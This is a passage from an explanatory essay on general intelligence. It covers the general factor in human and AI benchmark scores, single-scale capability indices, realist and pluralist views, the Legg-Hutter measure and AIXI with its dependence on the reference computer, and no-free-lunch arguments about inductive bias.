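These accounts make different predictions about teaching. If a tutor improved a child's vocabulary, Spearman's model would give no reason to expect better arithmetic, because vocabulary is an effect of g, not a cause of it. Under mutualism, arithmetic should improve over time. Under Thomson's model, it should improve only if the tutoring strengthened elementary abilities that arithmetic also uses. Researchers cannot distinguish between the three models using test scores from a single day.

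### The general factor in AI models

The same method works on AI models if each model is treated as a person taking the tests. After removing near-copies, Ilić and Gignac took 591 language models from a public leaderboard and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, as Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

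Other researchers again found a general factor in 2026. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Krakauer collected published scores for well-known companies' models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of one testing company's results, including scores on tests of paid professional work.

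| Sample | Models | Tests | Variation in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (typical studies) | – | – | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies use different methods, so the differences between the AI figures mean little. Zhu also counts one model at two effort settings as two models. Still, all the AI figures are well above the human ones.

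Part of the reason is that the samples mix old models with new ones and small models with large ones. If a school gave the same tests to pupils aged 5 to 18, almost every pair of tests would correlate strongly because older children do better at everything. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a trend over time to each benchmark and analysed only how far each model fell above or below it. The factor's share dropped from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the share of the variation that the tests have in common dropped from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a range from a slight rise to a fall of 33 points. Kearns controlled for model size instead of date, and the average correlation among 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

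The factor weakens under these corrections but does not disappear. Kearns argues that it largely reflects model size, and found that including size in the statistical analysis replaced one dominant factor with two large ones, at 41 and 36 per cent of the common variation. However, a version that rescaled the scores but left size out gave almost the same split, so size was not responsible for it. It is also unclear whether controlling for size is right. If larger models do better at everything because size gives them a general ability, then size is the cause of the factor and not a rival explanation. The same applies to controlling for release date, since newer models really are better.

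Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 publicly downloadable models. They found a general factor that rose reliably with model size, while most of the abilities specific to one benchmark hardly rose. But one factor alone did not fit the answers well, and adding a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks improved the fit.

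### Is the factor breaking up?

Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to split. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among models released after September 2024, when companies started to train models to reason at length before answering. The 64 per cent figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a trend.

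Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten pairs then correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces negative correlations, so they don't show trade-offs, in which being good at one kind of task makes a model worse at another. The five benchmarks had nearly equal loadings, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and any five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

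Zhu provides better evidence of more than one ability. Zhu found only one factor with the usual rule for counting them, but that rule can miss a weak second factor in 96 rows of data. So Zhu also hid each of four benchmarks of professional or computer-based work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained slightly more, 81 per cent. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors, but those methods were less accurate overall. One scale therefore captures most of the differences between these models, though probably not all of them.

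A general factor among AI models could also come from their training data, as Krakauer points out, since they learn from overlapping collections of internet text. This resembles Thomson's model, with the many facts and patterns in the text as the elementary abilities. A law exam and a medical exam both require following long sentences and working out percentages. A model that has learned more from the text, perhaps because it is larger, will do better on both. Shared data alone would not produce a general factor, because correlations depend on differences between models. Companies also train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind, which could raise many scores together.

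Benchmark scores cannot show whether this explanation is right. To test it, researchers would have to train models on deliberately different mixtures of text and check whether the factor still appeared. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether they measured intelligence or achievement, meaning the knowledge and skill a model picks up in training. They note that a general factor can appear at any level of ability. A group of models could do badly on every test and still show a strong general factor, so the factor is not evidence that any of them has reached human level.

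### A single scale for AI capability

Even without knowing the cause of the factor, one can use it to compare models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

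score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Few models have been run on every benchmark, but the method can compare two models that have none in common because some other models have been run on both older and newer benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which the formula converts to WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent.

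The scale works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation. It also closely tracked METR's separate estimates of the longest tasks each model can complete, measured by how long people need for them. But its errors followed a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham, analysing much the same data, found a second component of this kind and named it "Claudiness".

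Ho and colleagues assumed a single number from the start, though they say that AI capabilities cannot really be reduced to one. Their result shows that one number usefully summarizes how these models compare on these benchmarks, but not that the models have a single underlying ability. The number also depends on how people divide tests into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without any change in the models.

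Small differences on such scales deserve particular caution. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor, after controlling for things like who had submitted them, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed there.

### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the philosophical disagreement behind the statistics. Intelligence realists hold that a single universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each inseparable from the surroundings it developed in, and that there is no common standard for ranking them. Researchers may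 also take a position in between, such as believing in a universal process but testing each ability separately because nobody yet has a good overall measure.

One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which tracks how far and in which direction it has walked and uses this to work out a straight path home across almost featureless ground. The same method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal would do better to remember landmarks. Pluralists conclude that the best method of navigation depends on the place.

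Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a good path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they solve it. In Marr's terms, they are alike at the computational level. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "path planning". On their view, the ant has a different problem because its body, needs and world are different.

The ant shows that no one method is best everywhere, but we can still compare some navigators. An animal that used the ant's method in the desert and landmarks in the forest would do at least as well as the ant in both. We could call it the better navigator without deciding which place matters more, or whether ants see themselves as planning paths.

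Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If we judge every creature only by how well it copes with its own surroundings, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Realists sometimes argue that intelligence could have universal laws because physics has them, even though the world is complicated. This argument holds only if intelligence is built from universal parts, which pluralists deny. The g factor cannot settle the matter, because realists can interpret it as a sign of a single capacity and pluralists can interpret it as a convenient average.

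### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists but deny that it forms a single scale. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by how many kinds of goal a system can reach and in how many settings. Any single score depends on how much each type of task counts, and equally reasonable weightings would give the same system very different scores.

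People tend to overlook this problem because they compare themselves mostly with other people, who share roughly the same strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call that pattern "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to surprising errors even in fields where it excels. For example, in a memory game that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted from a clinical test, people mainly struggled to remember earlier moves, while several models playing from pictures failed even with a complete record of the game.

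A person who scores highly on an IQ test probably has other abilities too, because cognitive abilities are correlated in people. They may not be correlated in an AI system, so the same score is weaker evidence about what else the system can do. For the same reason, a silly mistake that would make us doubt a person's intelligence does not show that an AI system lacks general intelligence.

A strong general factor is compatible with a strange profile, because the factor describes how models differ from each other, whereas strangeness is about how their abilities compare with ours. Suppose three models score 90, 93 and 96 per cent in mathematics, and 10, 13 and 16 per cent at planning a route through a building. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet all three are far better at mathematics than at planning a route.

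This is why an index like that of Ho and colleagues can rank AI models reasonably well but would rank a human among them poorly. The AI models improve at most of the tests together, so changing the mix of tests usually has little effect on their order. A person might rank above or below a given model depending on how many tests involved mathematics and how many involved navigating a building.

A realist would treat this as a measurement problem, to be solved by choosing better tests. A thoroughgoing pluralist would abandon the overall comparison and report each ability separately. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view allows some rankings, because a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any reasonable weighting. But when each of two systems is better at something important, their order depends on the weights, as the Hendrycks score does. To rank a language model against a person or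 an octopus, a realist needs a reason for the weights that does not simply favour the tasks one of them is good at.

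## Is there already a mathematical theory of general intelligence?

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turn their definition of intelligence as success in many environments into a formula. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight, a rule that favours no species. The same mathematics describes AIXI, an agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter had introduced in 2000. The theory is meant to give intelligence a scale, as Thomson did for heat, and a limit, as Carnot did for engines.

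### Environments as programs

In the theory, the agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent will work this out after some rounds and change its guess.

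The reward takes the place of a goal. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, so chess and a version of chess that rewards losing are two different environments. Each environment is a program that takes the history so far and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter include all such programs whose total reward can never exceed 1. V, an agent's performance in an environment, is the total reward it can expect to collect there.

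There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth.

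Kolmogorov complexity, K, defines an object's simplicity exactly, as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff had used the same idea in 1964 to design a general method of prediction. Solomonoff induction starts with every possible program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match, then combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. If only a 10-bit and a 15-bit program are left, the shorter one has 32 times the weight, and its prediction gets a probability of about 97 per cent.

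This method learns quickly. Suppose that a program of K bits generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each time the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), the weight of the correct program, which always stays in. The total can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is. A similar bound holds for sequences that are partly random.

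The choice of reference computer hardly matters for prediction. A translator program of c bits lets one computer run programs written for another, so switching computers lengthens the shortest program by at most c bits and allows at most c more mistakes.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter multiply an agent's performance in each environment by the environment's weight, and add up the results:

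Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(environment)) × V(agent, environment)

Legg and Hutter call the total, Υ, the agent's universal intelligence. Narrow systems score badly. Deep Blue would collect plenty of reward at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do poorly in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has led to the best reward after each observation.

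A learner that also plans ahead scores higher still. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and slide down for a larger one. The table learner rests, while an agent that looks two steps ahead climbs.

AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with unlimited planning. It starts with every program that could describe its environment, giving simpler programs more weight, and shifts the weight towards those that best predict its experience. It then considers every possible future under each program and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It tries an unfamiliar action whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up now, so it needs no separate rule about when to explore.

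No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI. This is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make clear in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is the best only on average. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note if the answer is yes and keeping it if the answer is no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person is saying yes, but in that round the man shoots whoever says it. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. An intelligent agent does what is likely to work given the evidence, but a less intelligent one will sometimes do better.

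Legg and Hutter also use the unequal weights to answer the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no method beats another when every possible problem counts equally.

### Changing the reference computer

The weights depend on the reference computer. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. Agent A, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, scores

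0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.119

On another computer, the second environment might be the one with the shorter program. If the two complexities swap, the ranking of the agents reverses:

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score on original computer | Score on other computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.069 | 0.134 |

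Neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but they expected, without proving it, that the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference computer was simple. A translator of c bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^c. A 100-bit translator would cause a predictor to make at most 100 extra mistakes, but it could multiply an environment's weight by about 10^30.

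*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) showed that whoever picks the reference computer can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on a single environment of their choice. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that AIXI's score also depends on the choice of computer. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a different computer from the examiner's. Any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of the examiner's computer.

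Their main proof uses a threat. For any rule of behaviour, there is a possible world that is perfectly normal as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. A suitable reference computer gives this world about 99 per cent of the weight and everything else 1 per cent. An agent that breaks the rule can then expect a reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than that from obeying. Because it always obeys, it never finds out whether the threat was real.

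Leike and Hutter apply this to the task of predicting a string of bits. AIXI will keep following the rule even if that means getting only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. A predictor cannot get stuck like this because it sees the correct answer after every guess, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

These computers look contrived, but allowing only computers that can translate each other's programs with few extra bits would not exclude them. For a threat with 99 per cent of the weight, the rigged computer needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary computer's programs. The translator in the other direction must contain the rule, but a rule such as "do nothing" is short. What counts as "few" also depends on a reference computer, which someone still has to choose. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt to find a natural computer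 by looking at how easily all computers simulate one another. It failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

Other proofs that AIXI is optimal turned out to establish very little. Hutter had shown in 2002 that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter found that the same is true of every agent, including one that does nothing. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment brings them to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards one forever and punishes the other.

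Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Thomson made the same complaint about thermometers that depended on a particular substance. The Legg–Hutter measure improves on a list such as Hendrycks and colleagues' ten equally weighted domains because it replaces many separate choices with one, the choice of a reference universal Turing machine. But that choice can still reverse any ranking, and nobody has found a result that removes the dependence on it, as Carnot's theorem did for temperature.

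### What a computer can approximate

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a string, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of these run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all those that run forever in advance. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs without establishing that the latest one is the shortest.

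The same obstacle applies to prediction. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a second predictor, needing about the same computing time, would be right every time. So every practical predictor fails completely on some sequences that another practical predictor gets right. Solomonoff induction avoids this only because no program can run it.

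The original definition of the measure is unsuitable for testing real agents, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, proposes testing them on a sample of randomly generated environments. The sample still comes from a particular computer, so the scores remain just as relative to the choice of computer.

A computable version of AIXI called AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so a limit of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, allows roughly 10^30 programs. The choice of reference computer can also make AIXItl perform badly. In one example from Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it prevents AIXItl from taking any action. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that brute-force approximations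 need very rapid increases in computing power to make steady gains in intelligence.

Another approach is to give up universality. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) presents algorithms for predicting highly repetitive sequences. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with measures that a computer can calculate, such as how far a standard file-compression method can shrink the sequence. When a sequence is repetitive enough, the algorithms make few mistakes and run in time almost proportional to its length. They have no such guarantee for sequences like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which contain no obvious repetition.

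It might be possible to keep more of the original. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes how to predict sequences efficiently if there is a feasible way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores programs that run for too long. There is reason to doubt that such a method exists. Modern encryption relies on short, fast programs whose output looks like noise to anyone without the key. A good enough estimator would detect that the output has a short description, and so could be used to break the encryption.

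Neural networks offer a different kind of approximation. Language models are usually trained to give high probability to the text that actually follows, which is mathematically the same as compressing the text well. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that training on a large part of the internet can be viewed as a limited form of universal compression. Adding planning to such a predictor would give something with roughly the structure of AIXI. They consider this partial, inconclusive support for the view that current methods can go much further.

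*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction. Any good predictor exploits statistical regularities, so predicting ordinary text well is compatible with Solomonoff induction but is not evidence of it. This objection is sound but limited. A more telling test would use data like the digits of π, which a model can predict by finding the program that generates them but not by counting patterns.

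*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates how much an imperfect copy of the ideal predictor can lose. Let w be the weight that the ideal predictor gives at the start to the true environment, and let η measure how far the copy departs from the ideal. Apart from constant factors, the bounds on total error are

ideal: log(1/w)

approximate: log(1/w) + η/w

With Solomonoff's weights, an environment of 20 bits has w = 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The ideal error is around 20, while the approximation can add a million times η. For an environment of 100 bits, η would have to be below 10^(−30) to keep the added error under 1. The paper proves that the extra term is unavoidable in the worst case, though it may be much smaller in a real environment.

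A small departure from the ideal can therefore ruin the guarantee in the complex environments where intelligence is most useful. Judging by the formula, an agent might avoid this by starting with a much larger w for the environments it will actually meet. But it would then give up Solomonoff's neutral starting point, and its success would depend on whether its assumptions suit the world.

### An agent outside its own world

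Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would wrongly assume that nothing in its environment can change how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect anything in the game to rewrite their mind. A real machine is part of the world, and a power cut or a virus can stop it or alter it.

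Part of the reason is that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. The environments it considers therefore exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair. Ordinary AIXI predicts its observations and treats its actions as a free choice. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's method to predict the whole history, including actions, as if a single program had produced it. They test it on a trivial environment that repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably assigns a high probability to the environment repeating the next action. Ordinary AIXI's predictor does not fail in this way.

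This happens because a program can stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns any environment without randomness, whatever the agent does. Environments with randomness remain an open problem. The failure also requires a very peculiar, uncomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, so the fault they have shown in its predictor may not affect its behaviour.

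The guarantees for AIXI also require the true environment to be among those it considers, a condition known as having a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents predict one another. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies the other might be using, and each chooses the best response to that list. Ann's chosen strategy may not be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his best response may change to something that is not on Ann's list, and adding that may change Ann's response again. Each list must already include the strategy the other person would choose.

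Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California, found such lists in 2015 using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that can consult the device. The oracle answers at random when either definite answer would be wrong, as when a program consults it to predict the program's own output and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers "1" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

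A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. No program can act as the oracle, but a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. No one has shown this for the original AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter consider it a serious limitation that this version still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it would imply about an agent that improves itself.

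Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use such oracles for an agent named AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts how much reward each action will lead to, usually takes the best one, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that its performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided that it has a grain of truth. AIXI lacks this guarantee because it never acts at random. The proof shows that this kind of ideal performance does not require an explicit model of the world.

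However, "the best possible" means the best from the agent's current situation, however it got there. Leike and Hutter had noticed the same weakness in a similar standard. An agent that falls into a pit with no way out and no rewards still meets the standard, because no agent could do better there. Random actions would lead AIQI to test threats, which would free it from an empty threat but expose it to harm if the threat were real.

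Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and abandon the division between agent and environment. Their agents consider whole universes, each a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. An agent therefore has to predict its own behaviour along with the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal predictor exists for universes containing agents that use that same predictor. Such agents can form consistent predictions of each other without an endless regress of "I think that you think that I think".

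This changes how the agents behave towards others like them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Under standard game theory, a player should betray even an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues' agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it has a reason to cooperate. They trace this reasoning to the preference for simplicity, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to cooperate for this reason, and the proof does not settle the question.

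The theory fixes AIXI's picture of itself, but agents that use the new predictor can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas reflective oracles allow planning without a limit. AIXI's other two problems remain. The theory still relies on an oracle that no computer can fully provide, and its weights still depend on a reference computer.

### Limited time and memory

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency an important goal for engineers, but not part of intelligence. Wang, by contrast, makes limited resources part of his definition.

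The rat example is persuasive about what the word "intelligence" means, but it does not explain how the rat would manage with such a small brain, and a theory of real agents has to do that. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The agent in their proof is a look-up table that stores AIXI's first moves for every possible history and then does anything. If each reward is worth 5 per cent less than one a step earlier, and there are ten possible observations at each step, the table would have to cover 90 steps and contain about 10^89 entries to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. That is more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be highly intelligent by their definition. The proof does not show how a machine that could exist might achieve a similar score.

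AIXI is also hard to compare with existing systems. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model. Alternatively, the trained model can be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method may do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to do better only when the tests are broad enough.

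The theory explains how an ideal agent could be good at so many things. A single procedure that prefers simple hypotheses, updates them on evidence and plans with the result can learn to predict any computable environment, without special machinery for chess or language. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a single mechanism can serve many purposes, at least when computing power is unlimited. An agent with limited time and memory has to leave out most hypotheses and most possible futures. The theory does not identify which ones the agent can safely ignore, or explain why a neural network trained on text should ignore the right ones.

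Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for building a modern engine, and concede that the theory has not been the main driver of recent progress in AI. The comparison is a little generous, because an engineer who knows the two temperatures an engine runs between can use Carnot's formula to calculate how far it falls short of the limit. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score or how far below it any language model is.

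## Why can one system be good at many different tasks?

A learner has to guess about cases it has not seen, and its examples alone never determine which guess to make. It must therefore favour some explanations of its data over others, a preference researchers call its inductive bias. For example, a program that assumes neighbouring pixels belong together has an advantage in recognising faces. It is harder to see how a single bias could suit tasks as different as chess and contract law.

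### Eight possible worlds

Suppose a learner has studied some mushrooms, each labelled edible (E) or poisonous (P), and must now label three new ones. There are eight possible combinations of labels, and the earlier examples logically rule out none of them. The table shows how many labels two predictors would get right.

| True labels | Predictor guessing EEE | Predictor guessing EPE |
|---|---|---|
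| EEE | 3 | 2 |
| EEP | 2 | 1 |
| EPE | 2 | 3 |
| EPP | 1 | 2 |
| PEE | 2 | 1 |
| PEP | 1 | 0 |
| PPE | 1 | 2 |
| PPP | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other predictor also averages 1.5. Each mushroom is edible in four of the eight worlds and poisonous in the other four, so any guess about it is right half the time.

This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems with two labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe a second version, in which for every learner there is some task that it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly.

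A learner can get a good bias from experience or evolution only if there was some bias to begin with. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows why with imaginary creatures that each have a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures face one number, and only those that respond with the same number survive. If every possible set of responses is equally common at the start, then after tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors respond correctly to those three numbers. But when they face a new number on the fourth day, only one in 19 survives, the same as on the first day. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if some sets of responses were more common than others in the original population.

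### Simple data and simple networks

The usual reply is that the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Suppose the combination EEE has a probability of one half, and the other seven share the rest equally. The predictor that guesses EEE can then expect 2.14 correct labels and the one that guesses PPP only 0.86, so the first gains over chance exactly what the second loses. A learner can therefore beat chance, but only if its bias suits the world it is in.

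Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity, in the sense of low Kolmogorov complexity. Almost all the data in Wolpert's average has no pattern. At most one in 512 strings of bits has a description 10 or more bits shorter than the string itself. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, the results were usually much smaller than the originals, even after counting the size of the network and the decompression code.

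They then looked for the same bias in the networks. In one experiment they used networks designed for images, which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. They fed these networks rows from tables about things like airline delays, turning each column into a pixel, so that neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still performed well. A standard bound explains most of this success by how far a trained network can be compressed:

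error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here K is the compressed size in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 100,000 examples and a network that compresses to 1,000 bits, the two error rates differ by at most about 6 percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so even a huge network can generalise if training finds a simple solution.

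Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... The probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, much as in Solomonoff's weighting. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained networks of the GPT-2 design, with random parameters. These too produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones.

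This is good evidence that the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out broad learners in practice, but it does not fully explain breadth. Simplicity still depends on the choice of reference computer, and the experiments used arithmetic formulas and repeating patterns, which seem simple to people. A bias toward repetition is also far from enough to explain how a system could understand contract law.

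The argument also does not explain why the world suits this bias. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a common view among philosophers that every learner starts from restrictive assumptions with no absolute justification. Even the assumption that a computer could generate the data is such a restriction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a description is for someone who already has certain information. For a reader who knows the play, "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description of a very long string. This proposal makes the dependence on a starting point explicit but does not remove it.

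Finally, a bias that so many networks share cannot by itself explain why some can do a much wider range of tasks than others. The image networks and GPT-3 both favoured simple solutions, but only GPT-3 could translate French. A short program may also be hard for a network to learn. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the network design behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. This keeps them from running many short algorithms that would generalise well, and they sometimes learn unreliable shortcuts instead.

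### What tasks have in common

Breadth is easier to explain if a learner can reuse what it learned from one task in others. In the earlier example, Alice memorises routes through a new town, while Beth studies a map. A town with 20 destinations has 190 pairs of places, so Alice would need 190 routes to travel between any two. Beth's map might show 30 roads, which she can combine into all 190 routes. If a road closes, she has one change to make, whereas Alice would have to relearn every route that used it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that Beth would be better at designing the streets of another town.

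Beth's method works because the routes share roads. If every pair of places had its own tunnel, a map would be no shorter than a list of routes, and Beth would have no advantage.

Learning theory offers a way to measure the benefit of sharing what is learned across tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that when a learner trains on n tasks from the same source, the bound on the gap between its training error and its error on new data shrinks by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the bound is a tenth as large, the same improvement as from 100 times as much data on one task. The result limits only the gap, so a learner whose tasks conflict could still do equally badly on training data and new data.

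Training a network on one task sometimes makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same parameters. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, known as "negative transfer". One remedy is a network with many specialised parts and a mechanism that sends each input to only a few of them.

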